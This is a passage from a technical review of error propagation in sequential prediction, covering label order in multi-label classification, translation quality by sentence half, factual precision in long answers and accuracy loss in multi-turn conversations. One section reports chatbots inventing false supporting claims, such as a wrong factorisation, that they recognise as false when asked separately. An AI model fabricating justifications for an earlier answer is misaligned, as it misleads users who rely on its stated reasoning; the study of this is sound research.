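| Order-free training, Tsai and Lee | Reuters news, 1987 | Micro-F1 | 86.2 | 87.2 |
| Order-free training, Tsai and Lee | Audio Set | Micro-F1 | 44.8 | 46.5 |
| Reward for the set, Yang, Luo and colleagues | Reuters news, larger collection | Micro-F1 | 87.1 | 87.9 |
| Order learned per item, Li and colleagues | Average of four datasets | Macro-F1 | 57.2 | 59.2 |

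The gains are 0.8 to 2.0 points, about the same as the two-point gap between the best order and left to right in the earlier experiment with all 24 orders of four labels. Order doesn't account for all of the last gain, because Li and colleagues also made the network less likely to stop early, which added 0.6 points. On Audio Set, independent predictions reached 48.0, better than either sequence model in the table. Adding them to the order-free network raised its score to 48.8.

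As with nested stacking, order-free training was less successful when only a completely correct set of labels counted. The share of completely correct sets fell from 42.1% to 40.3% on the abstracts and from 14.0% to 11.7% on Audio Set, but rose by half a percentage point on the Reuters news.

#### Own mistakes or freedom of order?

Order-free training changes both the label order and the prefixes the network sees. Tsai and Lee separated the two with a version that sampled only correct labels during training, so the network never saw a wrong prefix. They used a new split of the abstracts, with 2,000 test items whose label combinations occurred in the training data and 2,000 whose combinations did not.

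| Training | Familiar combinations, micro-F1 | New combinations, micro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order, correct prefixes | 73.0 | 50.8 |
| Fixed order, scheduled sampling | 73.6 | 51.7 |
| Order-free, correct prefixes | 72.6 | 51.3 |
| Order-free, own prefixes | 74.6 | 52.1 |

Letting the network predict labels in any order made almost no difference when it was trained on correct prefixes. Training it on its own prefixes then added 2.0 points on familiar label combinations and 0.8 on new ones. This is good evidence that wrong prefixes cause some later errors, and that the effect on this task is small. Tsai and Lee expected the mismatch between training and prediction to do most harm on new combinations, but the order-free network gained more on familiar ones.

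In the original test set of 1,000 abstracts, the true label sets included 43 combinations that were absent from the training data. The network with the fixed order produced only one such combination, while the order-free network produced 30, though these may not all be correct. This fits the idea that a label already written can bias later ones towards frequent combinations.

Tsai and Lee also plot accuracy by position on Audio Set. It falls steeply for all models, which they attribute to errors that spread. But a missing label counts as wrong, so a network that stops too soon scores badly at every later position. With a fixed order, the later labels are also rarer. The two order-free versions did better after the second position, which is stronger evidence that errors spread than the decline itself.

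#### Hard labels first

Li and colleagues found that predicting the hardest labels first worked better than predicting the easiest first on Reuters news from 1987, using a pretrained network called BART. They ranked the labels by how well a network trained in a random order predicted them, then trained one network on each of the two orders. If spreading errors were the main way that order hurts predictions, starting with the easiest labels should have worked better.

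| Order in training | Difficult labels, F1 | Easy labels, F1 | All labels, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random order for all items | 44.9 | 84.4 | 64.7 |
| Hardest first | 47.9 | 84.2 | 66.1 |
| Easiest first | 40.4 | 85.1 | 62.8 |

They attribute this to training. The earlier labels are always correct during training, so the network can guess a late label from them and learns less about how to recognise it in the text. In line with this, when they moved three topics, including shipping and vegetable oil, to different places in the order, a topic's scores tended to fall the later it came.

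These comparisons depend on few stories, because order makes no difference to a story with a single label, and Tsai and Lee report that more than 80% of the stories in this collection have just one. The scores also give rare topics the same weight as common ones. Alphabetical order scored 62.6, two points below random order. Neither order is based on difficulty, so a gap of this size can arise between two arbitrary orders.

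A fixed order also makes a network miss labels. With three fixed orders, networks predicted only about 1% of the sets with several labels in an order different from the training order, so a network that skips a label at its usual place will almost never add it later. Li and colleagues then trained with a new random order for each item, which raised recall to 62.4%, compared with 57.7% to 60.3% for the fixed orders.

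Yang, Luo and colleagues got a different result when they shuffled the training labels of the larger Reuters collection. The share of items with any error rose from 33.2% to 36.3% for the ordinary sequence model, but only from 31.4% to 31.8% for the model with the set-based reward. The results may differ from those of Li and colleagues because Yang, Luo and colleagues trained their network from scratch, so it had more to learn from a regular order. The choice of metrics may also matter. Yang, Luo and colleagues used a score for whole sets and micro-F1, while Li and colleagues used macro-F1, which gives more weight to missed rare labels. Even with shuffled labels, the ordinary sequence model got more whole sets right than independent classifiers, which made an error on 39.3% of items.

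### Labels in a hierarchy

Some labels form a hierarchy, in which every specific label (the child) belongs to a more general one (the parent). A model can write either one first. In *RADAr*, Younes, Galke and Scherp (2025) trained a network to write the child first and tested it on 9,397 descriptions of scientific papers from Web of Science, each with exactly one child label and one parent label.

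The network made mistakes on 1,630 items. In 852 of them only the child label was wrong, and in 778 both the child and parent labels were wrong. The parent label was wrong 48% of the time after a wrong child label, and never after a correct one. Younes and colleagues attribute this to exposure bias, because the network builds on its first error.

The network seems to do little more than look up the parent of whatever child it wrote. If so, the wrong child in each of the 852 cases happens to have the same parent as the right one. Younes and colleagues also trained a network to write only the child and took the parent from the hierarchy. It scored 87.11 in micro-F1, against 87.19 for the network that wrote both. So the wrong child does determine the wrong parent. But a network that chose the parent directly from the text might also have got many of these 778 items wrong, since the network that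 wrote both had already assigned the paper to the wrong field.

Training the network to write the parent first partly tests this. Micro-F1 fell from 87.19 to 86.55, or from 2,408 wrong labels out of 18,794 to about 2,530. The difference is small compared with the number of errors in either order, so most errors seem to come from the difficulty of the texts.

On *New York Times* articles, whose labels form eight levels, the order of the labels mattered more. Writing general labels first lowered macro-F1 from 69.09 to 66.43. But most of the 3,791 faulty answers were the wrong length, with 1,805 too short and 1,699 too long. The other 287 had the right length but wrong labels.

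Shuffling the labels hurt performance too, but Younes and colleagues' comparison overstates the effect because the shuffled version also lacked the markers that separate levels. On the *New York Times*, removing the markers alone lowered macro-F1 from 69.09 to 65.40, and shuffling the labels as well lowered it to 47.50. On the larger Reuters collection, removing the markers accounts for the whole loss.

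#### From general to specific

A model that starts with the general label can't reach the right specific label if its first choice is wrong. *HCRE* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, which chooses among 277 possible relations between two things mentioned in different documents. A list that long confuses language models, so the researchers arranged the options in a tree. A fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B first decides whether there is any relation at all, then picks a domain such as technology, a pair of types such as "object-software", and finally the relation itself.

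To limit errors that pass from level to level, the system checks each choice. The model names its best and second-best options. The program then asks the model again three times, replacing one or both options with their suboptions. If at least two of the three answers agree with the first choice, the model moves on to the next level. Otherwise the program deletes that choice and the model chooses again.

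Ma, Zhang and colleagues report the share of correct predictions at each level but not which items the shares cover. They almost certainly cover only the 2,558 test items that have a relation, and leave out the 38,182 that have none. Every share in their table corresponds to a whole number of items out of 2,558, and a model that was right on only 35% of all 40,740 items at the first level would be useless. The last two columns of the table, calculated from the reported shares, show how often the model was right at a level when it was right at the one above.

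| Level | Right, no verification | Right, with verification | Right after a right level above, no verification | Right after a right level above, with verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any relation? | 34.6% | 72.7% | – | – |
| Domain | 32.1% | 68.9% | 93% | 95% |
| Pair of types | 31.3% | 64.9% | 97% | 94% |
| Relation | 28.1% | 55.2% | 90% | 85% |

The researchers divide the errors into "wrong parent" and "sibling confusion", where the model chose the wrong option under the right parent. Without verification, 68.7% of the items at the last level fall under "wrong parent". Nearly all of these (65.4% of the items at that level) go back to the first question, where the model answered that there was no relation. The apparent spread of errors through four levels is therefore mostly a single wrong answer to a yes-or-no question, which the system counts again at each level.

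Verification, too, helped mainly with the yes-or-no question. At the last two levels the model was right less often with verification, probably because the additional items that got that far were harder. The F1 score for the yes-or-no question over all items rose from 47.3 to 58.2. Combined with the shares found, these scores imply that about 74% of the relations the model reported were real without verification, but only about 49% with it. The model missed far fewer relations but raised many more false alarms, which the shares found don't count. The F1 score for the exact relation still rose from 37.7 to 45.4.

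### Language models and their surest label

The order in which chatbots write labels depends on their prompts and training. Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently*, studied how versions of Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters write labels. After seeing ten solved examples, the models named the emotions in tweets and Reddit comments, the moral values in Reddit comments, and the objects in boxes described in text.

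The second label in a list was less accurate than the first. Propagation could explain this, but so could the order of the labels, because the researchers also found evidence that the models write the label they are most confident in first. Suppose a well-calibrated model gives "anger" a 90% chance of being right and "fear" a 60% chance. If it writes "anger" first in such cases, the first label will be right 90% of the time and the second 60%, even if neither affects the other. Detecting propagation in such a list would require planting a wrong first label.

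The models seem to decide on one label at a time. At each step, the larger or fine-tuned models gave almost all the probability to a single label. On the tweets, the second most probable label at one step was not the model's next label in 48% to 69% of cases, and in those cases the model hardly ever chose it later either. A probe on the internal activity of the 70-billion-parameter chat version at the first label predicted the model's own labels with an F1 of 0.86 on the Reddit emotions, but only 0.44 for labels after the first. On the tweets, the gap was much smaller (0.84 and 0.76).

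So a written label could influence the next choice. Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues also found that the 8-billion-parameter models gave each token of the earlier labels roughly ten or more times as much attention as each token of the prompt. Attention measures how strongly a model draws on each earlier token, so the models clearly use the labels in the next step. But attention doesn't show whether a wrong label makes that step worse.

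The closest thing to a control is a test in which the models judged each label in a separate prompt, so an error on one label could not affect the others. The scores are average F1 per item, on 200 items for each dataset.

| Model | Data | Labels written as a list | Each label judged separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion | Reddit emotions | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | Moral values | 0.59 | 0.51 |
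| Llama 3, 8 billion | Reddit emotions | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | Moral values | 0.26 | 0.22 |

Writing the labels as a list worked better than asking about each label separately in three of the four comparisons. The prompts also differed in other ways, since the separate ones asked whether a label was "reasonable", but there is no sign that sequential writing hurt these models' performance much.

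### From labels to free text

Errors are easy to measure in label prediction because the set of labels is small and fixed, and each item has its own correct label, which the model can determine from the item itself. These same features limit what label experiments can show about ordinary writing. A wrong earlier label is at most a misleading clue, while a step in a worked solution may depend entirely on the number before it.

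A model writing free text can also correct a mistake later, while a chain makes each decision once. Label sequences are short, too. The longest in Tsai and Lee's Audio Set test had 12 labels, which is too few to tell whether an error fades, persists or grows over hundreds of tokens.

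## Errors over the length of generated text

By 2018, several groups working on machine translation had noticed that the right half of a translated sentence tended to be worse than the left half. Their models generated text from left to right, so the usual explanation was that early errors led to later ones.

### Which half of a translation is worse

Wu, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Error Propagation in Neural Machine Translation*, tested this explanation by training two models for each language pair, one that wrote from left to right and one that wrote from right to left. If spreading errors were the main cause, the right-to-left model should do better on the right half of a translation, because it writes that half first. They cut each translation in the middle and measured the BLEU score of each half against the whole reference sentence, which makes the scores low.

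In a second test, the model received the correct preceding words at every step, so no earlier mistake could remain in the prefix. This is teacher forcing, used at inference instead of in training.

| Translation | Written from | Left half | Right half | Left half, correct prefix | Right half, correct prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | Left | 10.17 | 8.39 | 10.71 | 9.25 |
| German to English | Right | 9.41 | 7.83 | 10.41 | 8.45 |
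| English to German | Left | 7.90 | 6.60 | 9.43 | 8.36 |
| English to German | Right | 7.11 | 6.45 | 10.71 | 8.37 |
| English to Chinese | Left | 7.41 | 5.91 | 9.11 | 8.55 |
| English to Chinese | Right | 7.01 | 5.77 | 9.83 | 7.54 |
| English to Japanese | Left | 7.90 | 8.70 | 9.91 | 11.52 |
| English to Japanese | Right | 7.45 | 9.24 | 8.95 | 10.59 |

In English, German and Chinese, the left half scored higher whichever half the model wrote first, which the spread of errors can't explain. Errors did spread, though, since in all eight rows correct prefixes helped the half the model wrote second more than the half it wrote first.

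How much of the gap error propagation explains depends on the language. For the left-to-right models, correct prefixes narrowed the gap between the halves by about a fifth in the two pairs with German (from 1.78 points to 1.46 and from 1.30 to 1.07) and by almost two thirds for Chinese (from 1.50 to 0.56). Even these figures may overstate propagation, because a sentence has many acceptable translations and a correct prefix reveals which wording the reference uses. This hint helps the second half more, much as a word copied to the front of a sentence made the rest easier to predict in the experiment by Yang and colleagues.

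Wu and colleagues attribute the rest of the gap to grammar. An English sentence usually names its main subject first and adds detail afterwards, while a Japanese sentence puts the detail first. In the Japanese translations, the right half scored higher in both writing directions. In the English training sentences, three-word sequences from the left half were on average more than twice as frequent as those from the right half, while in Japanese the right half had the more frequent sequences. So the half with more predictable phrases seems to score higher.

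Turkish, which also puts detail first, only partly fits the pattern. The left half scored higher in ordinary left-to-right generation, and the right half scored higher (7.96 against 7.44) only when the model was given correct prefixes. Spreading errors therefore outweighed the effect of grammar in ordinary use. Wu and colleagues concluded that the literature had overstated the role of error propagation, but their results support this better for German and English than for Chinese and Turkish.

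### A wrong answer, then false support for it

Chatbots can make a different kind of early mistake, which is to answer a question before working it out. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, put 1,500 yes-or-no questions to the versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 available at the time. There were 500 questions of each kind:

- Is this number prime? The numbers were all primes between 1,000 and 20,000, so the answer was always yes.
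- Did any US senator represent this state and attend this college? The answer was always no.
- Given a list of 12 flights among 14 cities, can one travel from this city to that one? The answer was always no.

ChatGPT began its answers with "yes" or "no" 98.4% of the time and GPT-4 95.7% of the time. ChatGPT was wrong on 60.1% of the questions and GPT-4 on 83.4%. These rates are a poor measure of general ability, since every question in a set has the same correct answer and a model that leans toward the other answer gets almost all of them wrong.

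The models gave a justification for every wrong answer. For example, GPT-4 wrongly said that 9677 is not prime and justified this with the false claim that 13 × 745 = 9677. The researchers then asked about each claim on its own in a new session, for example whether 9677 is divisible by 13. GPT-4 rejected 87.0% of its own false claims and ChatGPT rejected 67.4%. The researchers call the rejected claims "snowballed" because the models could recognise them as false and made them only to back up an earlier mistake.

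Two of the four effects appear here. The "no" is a premature commitment, since testing whether a number is prime takes more steps than a transformer can perform before it writes one token. The invented factors are an example of propagation. The evidence for propagation is good, but the correct reply to the check on a false claim was always "no", so a model that tends to deny things in short checks would also score well. ChatGPT clearly did not have this tendency with numbers, as it rejected only 36.9% of its false factors.

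Adding "Let's think step by step" to the questions, so that the models reasoned before answering yes or no, cut the error rate to 9.4% for ChatGPT and 3.9% for GPT-4. Of the 58 mistakes GPT-4 still made, 55 contained a claim that it rejected when asked separately. A mistake in the reasoning can still lead to another. In one reply, ChatGPT wrote that three flights left city E, when there were only two, and in the next step it chose the nonexistent flight.

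### Newer models that answer first or reason first

Newer models still lose accuracy when they have to answer before reasoning. In *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) asked models to put the answer before or after the reasoning. With the answer first, Qwen2.5-7B lost up to 67% of its accuracy and solved only about 23% of GSM8K problems.

LLaDA, the masked diffusion model, solved about 55% of GSM8K problems in either format. Yu and colleagues attribute this to its freedom to fill in the answer late, wherever the answer appears in the text. On artificial problems with a known level of difficulty, it filled in the answer at around step 10 of 256 for simple sums and around step 203 for nested formulas. But in the test by He, Liu and colleagues, LLaDA did about as badly when it filled in the whole reply in order of confidence, and much better when it wrote in blocks from left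 to right. The 55% could instead mean that LLaDA commits too early in both formats.

Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, found a similar effect with the single question of whether someone who wants a clean car should walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters from home. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. With a ten-line prompt that told it to describe the situation and the task before recommending an action, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in all 20 trials, and again in 100 further trials. Jo then put the same instructions into a real interview-coaching product's prompt of more than 60 lines, which included "Lead with specifics". Claude was right in none of 20 trials with one user profile and in six of 20 with another.

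One reply began "Short answer: Walk." but then correctly explained that the car had to be at the car wash, so the early mistake did not spoil the reasoning. The two prompts differed in much more than the order of answer and reasoning, so the drop can't be attributed to order alone. Claude's extended thinking was also off in these trials.

Thinking before answering helped a smaller model only a little. In *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), Jo put the same question to Qwen3-8B 210 times, using five different prompts. The model recommended walking 194 times and driving, the correct answer, ten times. It did not commit in the other six replies. Nine of the ten correct answers came with thinking switched on, but 85% to 100% of the sampled replies in that mode were still wrong, depending on the prompt. Thinking had looked much more useful in an earlier run, but only because a limit of 1,024 tokens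 cut off many replies before they reached an answer.

Jo also used an *activation oracle*, a model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. Just before Qwen gave its answer, the oracle's output was "walk" for 15 of 22 replies, compared with 4 of 23 readings on unrelated prompts. It was "walk" for five of the six replies that went on to recommend driving. These small samples suggest that Qwen starts out leaning towards the wrong answer and sometimes corrects it while reasoning. If so, the written text doesn't cause the mistake, and the thinking fails to correct it because it rarely gets to the one fact that matters.

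*The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) measured how often Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures, settles on a wrong answer partway through its reasoning. The researchers took multiple-choice questions that the model got wrong and checked which option it favoured at five points in its reasoning. In 33.8% of cases, the model favoured its final wrong answer by the halfway point and didn't switch afterwards. Correct answers may also settle early, so this figure doesn't show that settling early causes errors.

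Longer reasoning can make answers worse when the model lacks the knowledge it needs. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes reasoning traces from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, which at first expressed doubt about a factual question. With longer reasoning, it made up details, built on them, and became more confident in a wrong answer. This looks like an early error spreading, but the evidence comes only from reading traces. The researchers did not remove the first made-up detail to see whether the answer changed.

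### Are later facts worse?

Long answers contain dozens of facts, and researchers usually score them with the method from *FActScore* (2023). A program splits the text into *atomic facts*, short statements with one piece of information each, and checks each against a source such as Wikipedia. The score, *factual precision*, is the share of facts that the source supports. Early work with this method found more errors later in the text and suggested that errors build up.

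Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested that suggestion on GPT-4o in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*. They asked it for biographies of 183 people in about 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words. Precision was about 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For 140 other subjects, such as a virus, it fell only from 98.1% to 96.9%.

These averages understate the error rate of the added text because they include the earlier text. If the first hundred words of a 200-word biography are as accurate as a 100-word biography, and facts are spread evenly, then about 89.9% of the facts in the second hundred words are correct. The same calculation gives 89.4% for words 200 to 500. So the error rate roughly doubles after the first hundred words, from 5.5% to about 10%, and then hardly changes, whereas compounding errors would make it keep rising.

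The researchers ran three further tests on the biographies to look for the cause. In the first, they falsified the opening sentence and let GPT-4o continue. For example, they changed "Harrison Ford is an American actor, born on July 13, 1942" to "born on July 14, 1943".

| | First sentence | Second sentence | Everything after the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original opening | 97.08% | 92.01% | 90.79% |
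| Falsified opening | 82.95% | 91.50% | 91.17% |

The false opening did almost no damage to the rest of the text. This experiment used false facts instead of the scrambled Wikipedia text of the earlier experiments, and its result is good evidence against error propagation in biographies. The result doesn't extend to texts whose facts depend on each other, since few statements about an actor's film career follow from the actor's date of birth.

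The second test varied what came before a passage of fixed length. GPT-4o wrote 200 words on a person's career after a section on their early life. Precision in the career section was 92.50% when the earlier section had 100 words and 92.26% when it had about 400. After a section on personal life, it rose slightly. Position in the text therefore made little difference when the topic was new.

In the third test, GPT-4o wrote either 400 words on one topic or 200 words on each of two, with the same total number of words on each topic in both setups. Precision was 2.25 to 2.86 percentage points higher with two topics. For early life and career, for example, it was 88.27% instead of 86.02%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model uses its reliable facts first and then fills the remaining space with less certain ones. In one case, a 200-word biography of an Indian judge included a wrong year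 for his promotion that the 100-word version had left out.

One result is compatible with some error propagation. A fact was more likely to be unsupported if the one before it was unsupported, with a correlation of about 0.1. The researchers call this weak, but at an error rate of 9.5% it means that about 19% of facts are unsupported after an unsupported fact, compared with 9% after a supported one. Beyond the next fact, the correlation was close to zero. Part of the correlation between adjacent facts probably comes from the scoring, because one false sentence can yield several false atomic facts in a row.

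The checker makes mistakes. It agreed with the majority of three human judges on 89.3% of facts, so its error rate was about the same as GPT-4o's. Rare facts are also harder to confirm online, which could make long biographies look less accurate than they are. This would exaggerate the decline in accuracy, but it fits the explanation that later facts are more obscure.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain why a model keeps writing when it runs out of reliable facts. Most tests give no credit for admitting uncertainty, so training favours a plausible guess. The model can make such a guess even when the text before it contains no errors.

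### Wrong turns in conversation

In a conversation, the model's earlier replies stay in its input, and users often add information as they go. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured the effect of this with 600 instructions for six tasks, including programming, database queries and school maths. They split each instruction into parts, and a simulated user revealed at most one part per turn. One maths problem became "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?", followed by separate messages about how many snowballs he makes per hour, how many he needs and how many melt.

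The researchers ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models. When the models received an instruction in parts over a conversation, they scored on average 39% lower than when they received it whole. When they received all the parts at once as a list, they kept 95.1% of their original performance, so splitting the instruction lost little information. The two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest. The best runs on each instruction got only 16% worse, while the gap between the best and worst runs more than doubled.

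On programming and maths, the average score was 30.9 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it first did so in the last fifth. Laban and Hayashi suggest that early attempts contain guesses about missing details, which the model then fails to drop. The comparison may exaggerate the effect of answering early, because a conversation ended as soon as an answer was correct. If the researchers measured progress against the conversation's actual length, every correct first attempt would count as a late one.

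A version in which the user repeated all the parts in a final message gives a better estimate. That message contains everything in the list version, so any remaining shortfall must come from the earlier conversation.

| Model | All parts in one list | One part per turn | One part per turn, then all repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 |

The earlier conversation lowered GPT-4o's score by at least 14 points and GPT-4o-mini's by at least 18, about half of the total loss. Some of this may come from the user's piecemeal messages, but the models' own answers also affected later ones. Successive attempts at programs, queries and summaries got longer, and even correct programs were 27% longer than those written in a single turn, which suggests that the models kept parts of their earlier guesses.

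*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) still reports losses of 13.7 to 22.4 points for five models, including GPT-4o and versions of Grok, DeepSeek and Qwen. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that the models are capable enough but misjudge what the user wants.

Training results support the view that models already have the ability to answer well over several turns. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters in two stages. The models first learned to ask for missing details or wait for them. Each model then held its own conversations, and training moved its final answer towards the one the original model gave when it saw all the information at once. Afterwards, the models reached 92% to 100% of their single-turn performance on maths. The second stage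 resembles DAgger because the model practises answering after its own earlier text. No stronger model supplied the answers, so most of the drop in multi-turn performance came from behaviour that training could change.

### Success against length

If the error rate per token is constant, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so 90% becomes 81%.

Conversations show a different pattern. Laban and Hayashi split 31 instructions into between two and eight parts. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did much worse with two parts than with one, but further splitting made little difference. *ToolTurns* (2026), a test of models that use software tools, has a similar curve. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests, 65.4% on the first follow-up and 68.6% on the second. The automatic judge could not see tool results from earlier requests, so it may have marked down correct answers that reused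 them.

*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tested models on real patients' questions and their follow-ups. GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next, and GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2 before levelling off. Llama did worse with every question, but only 40 of the 238 conversations reached a sixth question. A single large drop is more consistent with a fixed loss of accuracy from depending on earlier turns, or with harder follow-up questions, than with a constant risk of error per token.

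Length and difficulty are also hard to separate in worked solutions. *Rethinking External Slow-Thinking* (2025) estimated how much information three small models' solutions to GSM8K problems shared with the correct answers. The loss of information grew much faster than linearly with length. But harder problems usually need longer solutions, so difficulty may explain the greater loss.

Long addition avoids this problem because the task is nearly the same in every column. In Mohsenvand's tests at 100, 300 and 1,000 digits, Claude Opus 5.5 failed on none, one and three of the 20 sums at each length. These counts closely match the 0.3, 0.8 and 2.7 failures predicted by a constant rate of one uncorrected error per 7,000 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol failed on none, two and one, which fits a rate of about one in 9,300. With an error in 1% of columns, the figure often used to illustrate LeCun's argument,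 a model would get a 1,000-digit sum right about once in 23,000 attempts.

So a constant error rate is compatible with these results, as long as the rate is very low. This rate counts only the errors left in the final answers, because the models could check their working first. The results for the smaller Gemma 4 31B do not fit a constant rate. It got 17 sums right at 100 digits, which would predict about 12 at 300 and four at 1,000, but it got six and none. Hou and colleagues found the same kind of accelerating decline in 2025 models, though some of Gemma's failures may be replies that ran out of tokens.

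Few long tasks are as uniform as addition. If a task depends mainly on a few difficult decisions, as in Arbuzov and colleagues' model with two error rates, its length in tokens predicts success poorly.

### Why free text is the hardest case

An error rate per token has a clear meaning for sums, where each digit is right or wrong, but not for ordinary prose. After "Harrison Ford is an American actor", hundreds of words could come next, and most would be fine. Researchers therefore have to count larger units, such as facts, or compare the text with a reference that is only one of many good versions.

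Facts are also hard to score. When Zhao and colleagues compared checkers with human judges, the original FActScore program matched the judges on only 70% of facts, mainly because it used a single Wikipedia page. A more thorough checker that used Google matched them on 84% but took about 28 minutes per answer.

Checking facts one at a time can also miss that a paragraph is false as a whole. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) discusses a paragraph about Dick Hanley that combines facts about different people with that name. Wikipedia supports each statement for one of them, so the paragraph gets a perfect score. Precision also favors short text, since a model that omits doubtful claims scores higher than one that tries to be complete.

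The order of writing is the hardest part to control. Reversing the digits of a sum leaves the answer the same, but writing a paragraph backwards is a different task. Wu and colleagues needed a separately trained model for each direction, so their comparison of whole translations mixes the effect of order on writing with its effect on learning. Asking for the answer first in a prompt changes the wording and length of the reply as well as its order. Even with a diffusion model, reserving a position for the answer, as Yeom and colleagues did, changed the order by itself.
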